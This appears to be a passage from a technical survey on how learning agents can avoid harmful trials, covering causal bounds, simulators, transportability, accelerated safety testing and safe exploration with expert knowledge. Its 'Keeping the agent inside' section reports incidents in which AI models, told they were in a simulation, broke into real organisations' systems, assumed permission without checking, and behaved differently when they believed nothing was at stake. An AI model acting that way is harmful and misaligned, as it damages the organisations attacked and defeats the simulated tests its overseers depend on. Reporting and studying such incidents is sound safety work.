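If bounds don't rule an action out, they may still reduce the number of trials. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2024), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, call this combination of records and later trials *causal offline-to-online learning*. Zhang and Bareinboim's algorithm never assumes that an action could be better than its upper bound. They prove these limits on how often it tries an inferior action in T rounds, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between that action's rewards and the best action's:

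| What the records show about the inferior action's reward | Expected number of tries |
|---|---|
| Its upper bound is below another action's lower bound | 0 |
| Its upper bound is below the best action's true average, but not below any lower bound | At most 4 + 4e log log T, or about 33 in a million rounds |
| Its upper bound is at or above the best action's true average | About (log T)/D, as without records |

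In one of their simulations, two actions succeeded 66% and 36% of the time, and the bounds put the worse action in the middle row. Judging from the regret figures, over 5,000 trials a standard algorithm used the worse action about 60 times and the algorithm with bounds used it about twice. An agent that treated the raw rates in the records as correct used the worse action almost every time.

The older plant's valve falls in the bottom row. Based on the records, shutting it could lower the leak rate to 1.9%, which is better than the true 5.5% for opening it, so the logbook saves no trials. How much records help may depend little on how bad an action is. *Efficient Transfer Learning via Causal Bounds* (2023) tested six actions, two of which had the same true average. The agent never tried one of these two, because the bounds ruled it out, but tried the other about as often as agents without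 bounds did.

### Measuring what happens in between

Sometimes the records leave out the common cause but include a step between the action and the harm. Suppose opening the valve prevents leaks only by keeping a seal cool. The seal gets hot on 20% of open-valve runs and 60% of shut-valve runs. The older plant's logbook, still without pressure, now gives these leak rates:

| | Seal hot | Seal cool |
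|---|---|---|
| Valve open | 27.3% of 200 runs | 4.55% of 800 runs |
| Valve shut | 5.7% of 600 runs | 0.95% of 400 runs |

The agent can first work out how the seal's temperature affects leaks, then use that to find the valve's effect. Pressure influences the seal's temperature only through the valve, so comparing runs with the same valve position removes the pressure's influence. The operators opened the valve on half the runs, so a hot seal leads to a leak (27.3% + 5.7%)/2 = 16.5% of the time, and a cool seal (4.55% + 0.95%)/2 = 2.75% of the time. The leak rate is then 0.2 × 16.5% + 0.8 × 2.75% = 5.5% with the valve always open, and 11% with it always shut. The agent gets the same answers as before without using the pressure.

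In general,

P(leak | do(X = x)) = Σ_m P(M = m | X = x) × Σ_x′ P(leak | M = m, X = x′) × P(X = x′),

where M is the intermediate variable. This is correct under Pearl's *front-door criterion*. The action must affect harm only through M, no hidden common cause may link the action to M, and no hidden common cause may link M to the harm except by way of the action. If high pressure also heated the seal directly, the calculation would give the wrong answer.

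Intermediate variables also help an agent that runs its own trials, because it can learn from near misses, such as hot seals that don't leak, which are more common than leaks. Suppose an action overheats the seal once in 10 uses, hot seals leak once in 100 times whatever heated them, and cool seals never leak. Measuring the action's leak rate to within about 10% by counting leaks takes about 100 leaks, or 100,000 uses. An agent that already knows how often hot seals leak can get the same precision by counting hot seals over about 900 uses, which cause about one leak. For 100 such actions, that means about 90 leaks instead of 10,000. An agent that doesn't know how often hot seals leak needs about 100 more leaks to find out, but only once for all the actions.

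*Adaptively Exploiting d-Separators with Causal Bandits* (Bilodeau, Wang and Roy, 2022) studies the regret of agents that use this shortcut. In the paper, an environment is *conditionally benign* if the chance of each reward, given the intermediate variable, is the same for every action. In such an environment, an earlier algorithm, C-UCB, has worst-case regret of order √(mT), where m is the number of values of the intermediate variable. A standard algorithm, UCB, has regret of order √(KT), where K is the number of actions. With the plant's 6,561 actions and a seal that is either hot or cool, √(mT) is about 57 times smaller than √(KT). C-UCB needs to know beforehand how often each action leads to each value of the intermediate variable. Old records or tests with no toxic gas in the plant might provide this.

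But the action might also cause harm in another way. For example, opening the valve might shake a loose pipe joint and cause leaks even when the seal is cool. C-UCB would estimate the valve's effect on leaks only from the seal's temperature, so it could keep opening the valve forever. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that its regret can then grow in proportion to T.

They designed an algorithm, HAC-UCB, that doesn't need to know whether the assumption holds. It first tries every action equally often. It then follows C-UCB but keeps two estimates for each action, one from the action's own results and one that goes through the intermediate variable. If the two disagree by more than chance would explain, it switches to UCB for good. Apart from constants and logarithms, the worst-case regret is:

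| Algorithm | Conditionally benign | Not conditionally benign |
|---|---|---|
| UCB | √(KT) | √(KT) |
| C-UCB | √(mT) | T |
| HAC-UCB | √(mT) | At most T^(3/4) × √(Km) |

No algorithm can have the best figure in both columns. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that if an algorithm's regret never exceeds the order of √(KT), it must reach that order in some conditionally benign environment too. The bound in the bottom right is also very loose in practice. With 100 actions and two values, the published constants keep it above T, so it is meaningless until T reaches nearly 10¹⁵ rounds. In simulations, HAC-UCB did much better than C-UCB when the assumption failed, though not as well as UCB.

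HAC-UCB's opening trials are another problem when the goal is to avoid harm. With 100 actions and a million rounds, the algorithm uses each action 50 times, including the harmful ones, before the intermediate variable saves any trials.

### Choosing from records alone

An agent that can't run any trials has to choose an action from the records alone and keep using it. Suppose operators used one setting 3,000 times, with 60 leaks (2%), and tried 1,000 other settings 10 times each. If each of the others leaks 10% of the time, about 350 of them will have no recorded leaks. An agent that picks the lowest observed leak rate will choose one of those 350, which leaks five times as often as the well-tested setting.

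A *pessimistic* agent compares upper limits on the leak rate instead. The 95% upper limit is 26% after 10 clean runs and about 2.5% after 60 leaks in 3,000 runs, so the agent picks the well-tested setting. With so many settings to compare, it should use a stricter level than 95%, which would only widen the gap. For an untried action, the upper limit is 100%. By contrast, UCB favors actions with little data, which makes sense for an agent that will see the results and can correct its mistakes.

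Suppose the true leak rate of each action *a* is within b(a) of the observed rate. A pessimistic agent picks the action with the lowest upper limit, which is the observed rate plus b(a). That action's true leak rate is at most its own upper limit, and so at most the best action's upper limit. The best action's upper limit is at most 2b(best) above its true rate. The agent therefore does nearly as well as possible if the records cover the best action well, even if they barely cover the others. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020) extends this idea to sequences of decisions, where the records need to cover the situations and actions that the best policy would lead to.

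Pessimism about small samples doesn't protect against hidden common causes. In the older plant without pressure readings, the upper limits would settle near 9.1% for opening the valve and 3.8% for shutting it as the logbook grew, so the agent would shut it. No-assumption bounds don't fix this, because the upper bound for shutting the valve (51.9%) is still lower than the one for opening it (54.55%).

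But the agent can also leave the valve to the operators. The plant leaked on 129 of 2,000 runs (6.45%) under their control, and no hidden cause can make that figure misleading as long as the plant and the operators stay the same. A pessimistic agent would choose this option, which is slightly worse than always opening the valve but much better than always shutting it.

### Language models and passive text

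Language models learn mostly by predicting the next word in text that other people wrote. A lot of that text, such as lab reports and accident investigations, describes interventions and their results, so it contains evidence about causes as well as about which things go together. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, argue that the results of an experiment are still experimental when someone else reads about them. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) describes language models as absorbing the way scientists write about causes, which reflects real causes because the scientists understood them. Pietsch (2026), in *Words as Difference Makers*, goes further and compares training to experimenting, because training presents words in so many contexts that a model can learn which differences matter.

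Lampinen and colleagues tested whether passive training can teach an agent to experiment. They trained an agent only to imitate an expert that set each of five variables once, then used what it learned to raise a target variable. In the training graphs, variable D never influenced variable E. In the test graphs, D was the main influence on E. The agent ran its own experiments, found the new link and earned close to the maximum reward. A language model with 70 billion parameters also applied an experimenting strategy to a kind of cause that its four worked examples didn't include, but only when the examples contained explanations or reasoning.

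So an agent can learn from passive data how to experiment, but it still has to run the experiments when it meets an unfamiliar system. In the plant, an agent that copied this expert would set every variable at least once, including any that cause leaks.

*CausalNTP* (Arpit, 2026) identifies a weakness in next-word prediction itself. In the paper's synthetic world, random errors flip the sign of some values, and the errors carry over to whatever those values influence. A model that has already seen a variable's effects can use them to guess whether an error occurred. This improves its predictions in training but makes it worse at working out what the variable's causes imply. A model trained on the plant's logbooks might similarly learn to predict leaks from the repair orders that followed them, which doesn't help anyone decide whether to open a valve. In the synthetic world, listing causes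 before effects in the training data didn't solve the problem.

A model can therefore predict well without identifying causes correctly. In *CausaLab*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict a crystal's resonance frequency and to identify the causal links among its properties. With only records of six-variable systems, GPT-5.2-high got 92% of the predictions right, but its causal graphs scored just 0.47 on a scale where 1 is perfect. When it could also choose interventions, its prediction accuracy fell to 80%, but its graph score rose to 0.80.

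Giving a model the results of someone else's interventions doesn't fully replace letting it choose its own. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini the results of a well-chosen series of interventions on four-variable systems. Its share of correct predictions rose from 48% to 90%, but its graphs got worse. *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also found that models benefit from choosing interventions, not just from the data.

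People have the same difficulty. Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, asked adults to work out which of four objects switched on a machine. When the machine needed two particular objects at once, 69% of those who chose their own tests identified them, compared with 45% of those who watched the same tests and results. Both groups had the same evidence, so the watchers must have learned less from it. Adjustment formulas and bounds show how much an ideal learner could learn from records, but a real learner may learn less.

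Choosing interventions doesn't always help language models either. *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (Deb, Shah and Krishnan, 2026) tested models on small simulated systems with little data. Claude Sonnet 4.6's graphs scored 36% from records alone and 32% when it could also intervene, while random guessing scored 24%. A classical algorithm with a simple rule for choosing interventions scored 43%. The benchmark had only eight systems at each level of difficulty, and Deb and colleagues present the results more as a check on the benchmark than as an evaluation of the models.

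Hidden common causes and missing failures make the task even harder. Chen and colleagues tested 30 language-model agents on their drone game, in which each agent could send out 200 drones before settling on a design. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 4.5, reached a 68% survival rate, while the best possible designs reach 78% to 85%. The agents' reports earned any credit for causal reasoning in only 5% to 7% of sessions, so most successful designs probably came from trial and error. Stronger models released since these tests may score higher.

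Some of the failures came from stopping too soon. In Yang and colleagues' tests, agents typically left about half of their interventions unused, and agents that failed often settled on an explanation that contradicted their own data. Making GPT-5-mini check its explanation against the data it already had before answering raised its share of correct predictions on four-variable systems from 48% to 60%.

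## When can simulation replace harmful actions?

Records cover only what operators did. In a simulator, the agent can also try settings that operators considered too risky to use, without causing a real leak. It can restart the simulation from any state and repeat an action many times overnight. But what it learns applies to the real plant only if the simulator is accurate, and learning about rare harms requires great accuracy.

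### How accurate a simulator must be

Suppose the plant is again a Markov decision process, with runs of T steps. For each state and action, the simulator's probabilities for the next state may differ from the plant's. The *total variation distance* between the two distributions is the largest difference between their probabilities for the same event. If ε is the largest such distance over all states and actions, then for any fixed policy, the simulator's estimate of the chance of a leak within T steps is off by at most Tε.

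This result follows from an argument by Lobel and Parr (2024) in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*. They track the overlap between the simulated and real probabilities, which is the share the two have in common. After one step the overlap is at least 1 − ε, and each later step preserves at least that fraction of it, so after T steps it is at least (1 − ε)ᵀ. If we treat "has leaked" as a state the plant never leaves, the chance of being in that state after T steps is the chance of a leak within T steps. The simulated and real values of that chance therefore differ by at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ, which is never more than Tε.

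For a run of 1,000 steps and a tolerated error of 1%, ε must be at most 0.01/1,000, or 0.00001. An ε of 0.001 guarantees only that the estimate is within 63 percentage points of the truth. To check the plant's limit of one leak in 1,000 runs, the error would have to be well below 0.1%, so ε would have to be well below one in a million.

A better proof can't relax this requirement, because Lobel and Parr describe two systems that differ by as much as the bound allows. In the plant example, these would be a simulated plant that never leaks and a real plant that leaks with probability ε at every step. The worst case is therefore a hazard that the simulator leaves out. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that progress must come from better ways of training simulators, not tighter analysis.

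A simulator's error matters less if runs rarely reach the states where it occurs. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) uses a version of the bound that averages the errors over the states a policy visits in the simulator. If one simulated run in 1,000 overheats, and only for a single step, then an error of 10 percentage points in the probability of what happens next changes the estimated chance of a leak by at most 0.01 percentage points.

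Training an agent in the simulator is riskier than testing a fixed policy there. The agent searches for the policy with the fewest simulated leaks and may find one that looks safe only because of an error in the simulator. The simulator may underestimate the risk of the chosen policy by up to Tε and overestimate the risk of the best policy by the same amount, so the chosen policy's true risk can exceed the best policy's by up to 2Tε.

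### Checking the dangerous parts

Confirming that ε is as low as 0.00001 is hard. By the 3/n rule, showing that the plant has no unmodeled leak with a probability above 0.00001 per step takes about 300,000 real steps without a leak, or 300 runs of 1,000 steps. But 300 runs without a leak would also show directly, without a simulator, that the policy leaks on less than 1% of runs. For a single policy, checking the simulator by trial therefore takes as much real experience as testing the policy. The simulator saves trials when many policies share the same steps, or when engineers have other grounds for trusting it, such as well-tested physics.

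The problem is worst in states that operators avoid. Checking what happens at 9 bar with the vent shut requires running the plant that way, and those runs may be exposures. Learning the simulator from the operators' records doesn't help much, because the error bound also grows with the difference between the policy under test and the policy that produced the data (*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, 2022).

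Records of past accidents can be used to check a simulator without causing new harm. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* compares a traffic simulator with the real roundabout it models. The simulator produced 1.25 crashes per 10,000 km, and the real rate was 1.21. Its mix of crash types and severities also resembled the mix in police reports from 2016 to 2020. This is good evidence that the simulator is accurate for ordinary traffic at that roundabout, but weaker evidence that it is accurate for a new automated vehicle, which may get into situations that human drivers rarely create. A simulator can also get the overall crash rate right when its errors about particular situations cancel out.

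### When the simulator and the plant differ

A simulator can be wrong in some respects and still give useful answers. In *External Validity*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) study when experimental results from one setting apply to another where researchers can only observe. They call this *transportability*. For the agent, the simulator is the first setting and the plant is the second.

Pearl and Bareinboim start from a causal graph that both settings share and add a marker pointing to every variable whose mechanism might differ between the settings. A variable without a marker responds to its causes in the same way in both. They call the graph with its markers a *selection diagram*.

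In their first example, researchers run a randomized trial in Los Angeles and want to know the treatment's effect in New York, where people are older on average. If people of the same age respond in the same way in both cities, the researchers can take the Los Angeles result for each age and weight it by how common that age is in New York:

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) × P\*(z).

Here z is age, and the star marks probabilities in New York.

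The same formula works for the plant if the simulator has the wrong mix of raw materials. Suppose that, with the vent open, the simulated plant leaks on 1% of runs with pure batches and 6% of runs with impure ones. In the simulator, 10% of batches are impure, which gives an overall leak rate of 1.5%, but records show that 40% of real batches are impure. The agent can reweight the simulated results to get a leak rate of 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 6% = 3%, without opening the real vent.

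Reweighting is a mistake if the difference has another cause. Suppose the real batches are like the simulated ones, but the real impurity sensor is set differently and reports 40% of them as impure. The correct leak rate is then the simulator's original 1.5%. The share of "impure" readings is 40% either way, so the agent has to know why the readings differ. Pearl and Bareinboim give the example of language skills, which may differ between two cities because the people differ in age or because they learn to read at different ages.

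The agent can also correct for a difference in an intermediate step. Suppose opening the vent leads to a hot seal in 20% of simulated runs but 50% of real ones, because the real coolant pump is weaker. If a hot seal leaks 4% of the time in both settings and a cool seal never leaks, the leak rate is 2% in the plant instead of the simulated 0.8%. The agent needs real data on how often the seal gets hot, but not on leaks. This works if the vent and the seal's temperature have no hidden common cause.

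Some differences between a simulation and the real world can't be corrected. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2013) proves that an experiment's result doesn't transfer from one setting to another when the mechanism that produces harm may differ between them and a hidden common cause affects both the action and the harm. This is the smallest causal graph in which transfer fails.

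A plant version of their proof has a simulator based on old seals. Half of the batches need the vent open and half need it shut, and the simulated plant leaks whenever the vent is in the wrong position. The real plant has new seals. Its operators always set the vent correctly by reading a dial, but nobody records the dial, and the plant has never leaked. There are two possibilities:

- The new seals behave like the old ones. If the agent always opens the vent, the plant will leak on half its runs.
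- The new seals never leak. The agent can safely leave the vent open.

Both possibilities fit the plant's spotless records, and the simulator gives the same results in either case, so more data from either source won't show which is true. The agent has to set the vent wrongly in the real plant or learn about the seals in some other way, such as a bench test.

The agent can get the answer if only one of the two obstacles is present. If the seals are the same in both settings, the simulated result applies directly, even with a hidden common cause. If the seals may differ but there is no hidden common cause, the agent can get the answer from the plant's records alone, provided the operators have tried both vent positions.

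Bareinboim and Pearl also give an algorithm that takes any selection diagram and either returns a correct formula or shows that none exists. The algorithm can't check whether the diagram is right, so someone has to know which mechanisms might differ between the simulator and the real world. If they mark every variable as possibly different, the simulator provides no benefit.

### Causes that nobody included

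The basic theory assumes that the simulator and the plant have the same causal graph. Suppose again that opening the real vent shakes a loose pipe joint, an effect the simulator's designers never thought of. Pearl and Bareinboim explain that researchers can sometimes handle such a difference by starting from the graph of the real setting. But the designers can draw an arrow from the vent to the joint only if they suspect that opening the vent affects the joint.

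The agent can't discover this cause by running the simulator longer. A billion simulated runs would give a very precise estimate of how often a plant without a loose joint leaks. More runs reduce the error from having too few samples, but not the error from having the wrong model.

An agent can still make real discoveries in a simulator, as long as they follow from mechanisms the simulator's designers included. For example, if the simulator accurately models the physics of the coolant pump, the heater and the seals, the agent may discover a leak caused by three settings that nobody had thought to combine.

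### Making rare dangers common

Even a perfect simulator can be slow to reveal rare harms. Kalra and Paddock's calculation that self-driving cars need hundreds of millions of test miles also applies to simulated miles, if the simulated traffic is as uneventful as real traffic. In *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) proposed making other vehicles behave dangerously at a few well-chosen moments, then correcting the results for this.

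The correction is called *importance weighting*. Let P(x) be the probability of a drive x in normal traffic and q(x) its probability in the more dangerous test traffic. After n test drives, the estimated crash rate is

(1/n) × Σᵢ C(xᵢ) × P(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ),

where C(xᵢ) is 1 if drive i ended in a crash and 0 otherwise. Suppose another car cuts in sharply on one drive in 100,000 in normal traffic but one in 10 in the test, and that a fifth of these cut-ins cause a crash. Then 1,000 test drives produce about 20 crashes. Each has a weight of 0.00001/0.1, or 0.0001, so the estimate is 20 × 0.0001/1,000, or two crashes per million drives. It would take about 10 million drives in normal traffic to see 20 crashes.

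The estimate is correct on average because test traffic produces each kind of crash q/P times as often as normal traffic, and the weight cancels that factor. The estimate fails if some kind of crash occurs in normal traffic but never in test traffic.

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network to choose when the surrounding cars should make a dangerous move and which move to make. Most moments of driving contain no information about crashes, so they trained it only on those that do. In a related task, causing as many crashes as possible, they discarded 99.3% of the time steps. A network trained on all the data made no progress.

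They tested a simulated automated car on 400-meter drives along a two-lane highway and measured how many drives it took to estimate the crash rate to within 30%:

| | Normal traffic | Dangerous traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per drive | 0.000000158 | 0.00321 |
| Drives needed | 190 million | 91,000 on average |
| Crashes during those drives | about 30 | about 290 |

The last row follows from the other two. The method needs about 2,100 times fewer drives but causes almost ten times as many crashes, so it would be a bad way to test cars on public roads. It makes sense only where crashes are harmless. Feng and colleagues also used it to test a real car on two tracks, with virtual traffic around it. The car reacted to the virtual vehicles as if they were there, but hitting them could not cause damage or injury.

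The traffic used for training has to be varied as well as dangerous. When Feng and colleagues trained the network on traffic that followed the network's current strategy, the resulting tests underestimated the crash rate. They avoided this by collecting the training data with a separate, fixed strategy.

Feng and colleagues call their estimates "unbiased", meaning that they agree on average with estimates from simulated normal traffic, which the team built from records of real driving. If children never run into the road in that simulation, P(x) is zero for every drive on which a child does, so those drives add nothing to the estimate, whatever the weighting. Accelerated testing reduces the number of simulated drives needed but doesn't make the simulator more accurate.

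*A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) proposes getting more information from each drive by using risk fields, which rate the danger of a situation, to guide a learner continuously instead of waiting for rare crashes.

### Judging behavior that never happened

An agent without a simulator can learn one from data, but it still has to find out which simulated outcomes are harmful. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, proposed asking a person. Their method, ReQueST, has three steps:

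1. The agent learns a model of how its environment responds to actions.
2. It uses the model to imagine sequences of behavior, and a person labels each moment as good, unsafe or neutral. From these labels the agent learns to predict which states are unsafe.
3. The agent plans its real actions using both the model and the predictions.

The agent chooses what to imagine so that the answers are informative. It imagines behavior it expects to be very good, which can reveal where it is wrongly confident, and behavior it expects to be very bad, which it would never want to try. It also imagines cases where its predictions are uncertain and cases unlike any it has asked about before.

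In one experiment, an agent had to cross a square without entering a trap. It started in the corner far from the trap during training, but near the trap in the test. With ReQueST, the agent learned to recognize every unsafe state without entering any while it was asking questions, and it never entered the trap in the test. With two other methods, the agent could ask only about places it had visited. It rarely encountered the trap in training, learned nothing about it, and failed 75% of the time in the test.

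These results call for caution because a program with access to the right answers stood in for the person, and because the agent learned its model of the environment from random movements, which can themselves be unsafe. Reddy and colleagues suggest learning the model from safe expert demonstrations instead.

Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, did this with real people. The agent had to collect three apples in a virtual arena without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors, told not to fall, first explored the arena for a total of 160 hours, and the agent learned to predict what it would see after each action. One contractor then spent about 10 hours rating 700 simulated video clips, giving low scores when the agent got too close to the edge.

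| | Apples collected, out of 3 | Falls during training |
|---|---|---|
| ReQueST | 2 | 3 to 20 times fewer than ordinary training |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 3 | more than 900, even in the best case |

All the falls counted for ReQueST were contractors' mistakes. Rahtz and colleagues say that they didn't try very hard to prevent these, and that more careful contractors could bring the number close to zero. They also trained an agent without any of the recordings that included a fall, and it was about as safe in the final test. The agent didn't need to see a fall because people had taught it to stay away from the edge.

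This works only if there are visible signs of danger before the harm occurs. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor. The cup is safe until the robot lets go, so there is no warning comparable to seeing an agent walk toward the edge. People must also be able to recognize the danger. An engineer watching an imagined run of the chemical plant might notice the pressure climbing toward 9 bar, but not an impurity slowly corroding a seal.

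The learned simulator was also too inaccurate to show in advance whether the agent was safe. Apples flickered in and out of view, and long simulated sequences sometimes became a jumble of colors. Rahtz and colleagues therefore chose some of the training settings by how well the finished agents did in the actual arena, which they acknowledge wouldn't be possible in a real-world task. The count of training falls excludes any that happened during this tuning.

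### Keeping the agent inside

Simulation prevents harm only if simulated actions have no real effects. If someone mistakenly connects a training agent to a plant's live controls, every careless action the agent tries will affect the real plant.

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), the AI company Anthropic described four similar incidents from that year. During security tests, its Claude models were told they were in a simulation without internet access. A configuration error had left them connected, and they broke into real organizations' systems. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

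In July, Anthropic explained the first three incidents as operational failures in which the models apparently believed their targets were simulated. By September, it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased toward that belief despite considerable evidence against it. In the incident that worried the company most, the model repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated. When researchers reran parts of the test with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model still took harmful actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model realized during its test that the systems were real and stopped, but in most reruns it continued. A third recognized that its target was a real company and assumed, without checking, that it had permission to attack.

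Telling an agent it is in a simulation therefore doesn't contain it, and may make it less careful if the statement is false. Anthropic believes proper isolation from the internet would have prevented the incidents, but argues that models should behave well even when isolation fails.

The incidents also point to a limit of simulated tests. The Tε bound compares the *same* policy in the simulator and in the real world. An agent that acts differently when it thinks nothing is at stake effectively has two policies, and even a perfect simulator may reveal only one. When Anthropic recreated one of the scenarios in a simulation, the model from the most worrying incident took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about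 what the results imply for real systems.

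## When can human knowledge replace harmful actions?

An engineer who has worked at similar plants may already know many of the dangerous settings. If the agent trusts the engineer's warnings, it doesn't have to find those settings by trying them. But the engineer will miss some dangers, which the agent may then discover by causing harm, and will warn against some safe settings, which the agent will then avoid needlessly.

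### What a warning list saves

Suppose the agent has 1,000 actions. Fifty of them cause harm once in every 10 uses on average, and the other 950 never cause harm. If the agent drops each action the first time it causes harm, it needs about 500 uses of harmful actions, and 50 harm events, to find all 50. If people give it a list that names 45 of the 50, it needs only about 50 uses and five harm events to find the rest.

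A real list will also include some safe actions. If it includes 10% of the 950 safe actions, the agent loses the use of 95 of them, and only 45 of the 140 listed actions are harmful. Testing every listed action would recover the 95 safe ones but cause 45 harm events, or about one for every two safe actions recovered. Testing the 860 unlisted actions causes one harm event for every 171 safe actions. The agent should therefore avoid the listed actions unless it badly needs one of them.

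The five missed actions do more damage if the agent treats every unlisted action as safe and stops watching for harm. After using each of the five 100 times, it has had 500 exposures and about 50 harm events, as many as it would have had without a list, and the total keeps rising.

The missed actions may also be harder to detect than the listed ones. People learn about many dangers from accidents, so they are most likely to miss actions that rarely cause harm. If each of the five missed actions causes harm only once in 1,000 uses, the agent will need about 5,000 uses to find them all, though it will still cause harm only five times.

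### Starting from one safe setting

When the actions lie on a scale, an agent can sometimes explore without any exposures. A person must supply one safe setting and a limit on how fast the danger can change between settings. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) presents SafeOpt, an algorithm for this situation. Each setting x has an unknown value f(x), which the agent can measure with some error. The agent looks for the setting with the highest value but must never try one whose value is below a threshold h.

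In the plant, let x be the position of the coolant dial, from 0 to 90. Let f(x) be the seal's safety margin, which is how many degrees the seal is below its softening temperature. The threshold is zero. The engineer tells the agent that position 20 is safe and that turning the dial by one unit never changes the margin by more than 2 degrees. SafeOpt then repeats four steps:

1. Use all the readings so far to calculate a lower and an upper bound on the margin at each position. SafeOpt does this with a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that predicts the value at an untried position from readings at similar ones.
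2. Mark a new position x′ as safe if, for some position x already marked safe, the lower bound at x minus L × |x − x′| is at least h. Here L is the engineer's limit of 2 degrees per unit.
3. Among the safe positions, pick out those that might reveal more safe positions and those that might turn out to be the best.
4. Try whichever of these has the widest gap between its bounds, and go back to step 1.

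Suppose the margin peaks at 20 degrees at position 30, falls to zero at 50, stays negative until 60, and then climbs to 30 degrees at position 90. The agent knows none of this, but a few readings at any position tell it the margin there to within 1 degree. At position 20 it measures 12 degrees, so the true margin is at least 11. The dial would have to move at least 5.5 units to use up 11 degrees, so every position from 14.5 to 25.5 is safe. Moving upward, the agent can continue like this:

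| Position tried | Margin measured | Safe up to |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | 25.5 |
| 25.5 | 16.4 | 33.2 |
| 33.2 | 16.8 | 41.1 |
| 41.1 | 8.9 | 45.0 |
| 45.0 | 5.0 | 47.0 |

Each further step halves the remaining distance to position 49, where the margin is 1 degree and the agent can no longer be sure that the margin is above zero. The agent finds that position 30 is the best of those it tries, and it never tries an unsafe one.

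Sui and colleagues prove that, with a probability as close to 1 as the designer chooses, SafeOpt tries only safe settings and eventually finds one nearly as good as the best it can reach. It may not be able to reach the best setting overall. In the plant, position 90 has a larger margin than position 30, but the agent can't reach it because the positions between 50 and 60 are unsafe, and no safe position below 50 has a large enough margin to show that anything beyond that gap is safe. Any other algorithm with the same information and measurement error would have the same limit. If the engineer could name a second safe position, such as 70, the agent could explore the upper range too.

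Sui and colleagues also tested SafeOpt on recorded film ratings, counting a film as unsafe if the user rated it below the average for all films. For a user who liked *Return of the Jedi*, SafeOpt's first four suggestions all scored above that average, but an ordinary bandit algorithm's fourth suggestion, *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, did not.

An agent can avoid every harmful action and still cause harm. The seal's temperature shows the agent how close it is to trouble, but without that reading it could only count leaks. If a setting leaks on 0.05% of runs, half the plant's limit, measuring that rate to within about 0.02 percentage points takes around 50,000 runs and causes about 25 leaks. None of these runs is an exposure, because the setting is within the limit.

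### When the engineer's limit is wrong

Suppose the margin drops by 10 degrees per unit beyond position 40, not the 2 the engineer promised. After its reading at 33.2, the agent still concludes that 41.1 is safe. It tries that position, where the margin is −1 degree, and the seal softens.

The agent can't solve this by measuring L itself, because the trials needed to estimate L would already have to be safe, as Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*. Assuming a very high L can prevent the agent from moving. If the dial moves in whole units and the agent allows for changes of 20 degrees per unit, it needs a margin of at least 21 degrees to move. At position 20 the margin is 12 degrees, so the agent stays there forever.

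SafeOpt also depends on a less visible assumption. The bounds in step 1 are valid only if the agent knows an upper limit on how complex the function f is, by a technical measure called the RKHS norm. Fiedler and colleagues knew of no implementation that had calculated the bounds properly. Programmers had instead chosen their width by rule of thumb. To see whether this matters, Fiedler and colleagues ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one test function in each of three ways, with a valid L throughout:

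| How SafeOpt set its bounds | Runs with an unsafe trial |
|---|---|
| Rule of thumb: two standard deviations | 2,862 |
| Proper formula, complexity limit set to a quarter of the true value | 1,338 |
| Proper formula, correct complexity limit | 0 |

The formula was supposed to allow failures in at most 1% of runs, but with the wrong complexity limit more than 13% failed. Fiedler and colleagues know of no way to derive this limit from realistic engineering knowledge. Their own algorithm, LoSBO, instead judges safety using only L and the largest possible measurement error E, two numbers that an engineer can at least form an opinion about. It marks x′ as safe if a reading at x, minus E, minus L × |x − x′|, is at least h. The table for the coolant dial follows this rule, with E equal to 1. If L and E are both right, LoSBO never tries an unsafe setting.

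### Starting from one safe policy

In *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (2021), Liu, Zhou and colleagues proved a related result for agents whose actions affect what happens next. The agent acts in episodes, and its average harm per episode, measured for example by the number of leaks, must not exceed a limit τ. The agent knows one policy whose average harm, c₀, is below the limit.

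The agent follows the known policy until it has learned enough about the environment. It then uses the policy with the highest optimistic estimate of reward among those that stay within the limit even on a pessimistic estimate. With high probability it never uses a policy that breaks the limit, and its regret over K episodes grows only like √K. The main term in the regret is proportional to 1/(τ − c₀), so the agent learns slowly if the known policy is close to the limit.

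This result doesn't assume that similar actions are similarly dangerous. The agent can try a completely unfamiliar action as long as it does so rarely enough. Suppose the known policy causes a leak in 0.5% of episodes and the limit is 1%. An agent that replaces it with an untested action in one episode out of 200 stays within the limit even if that action *always* causes a leak, because 0.995 × 0.5% + 0.005 × 100% is just under 1%. By the definition used for the plant, each of those trials could be an exposure, so an agent can take harmful actions without ever violating an average limit.

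Liu and colleagues show that if the agent knows only that a safe policy exists and how much harm that policy causes, the total amount by which the agent exceeds the limit can stay below a constant, however many episodes there are. This total is net, so episodes under the limit offset those over it.

### An expert's guess at the causal graph

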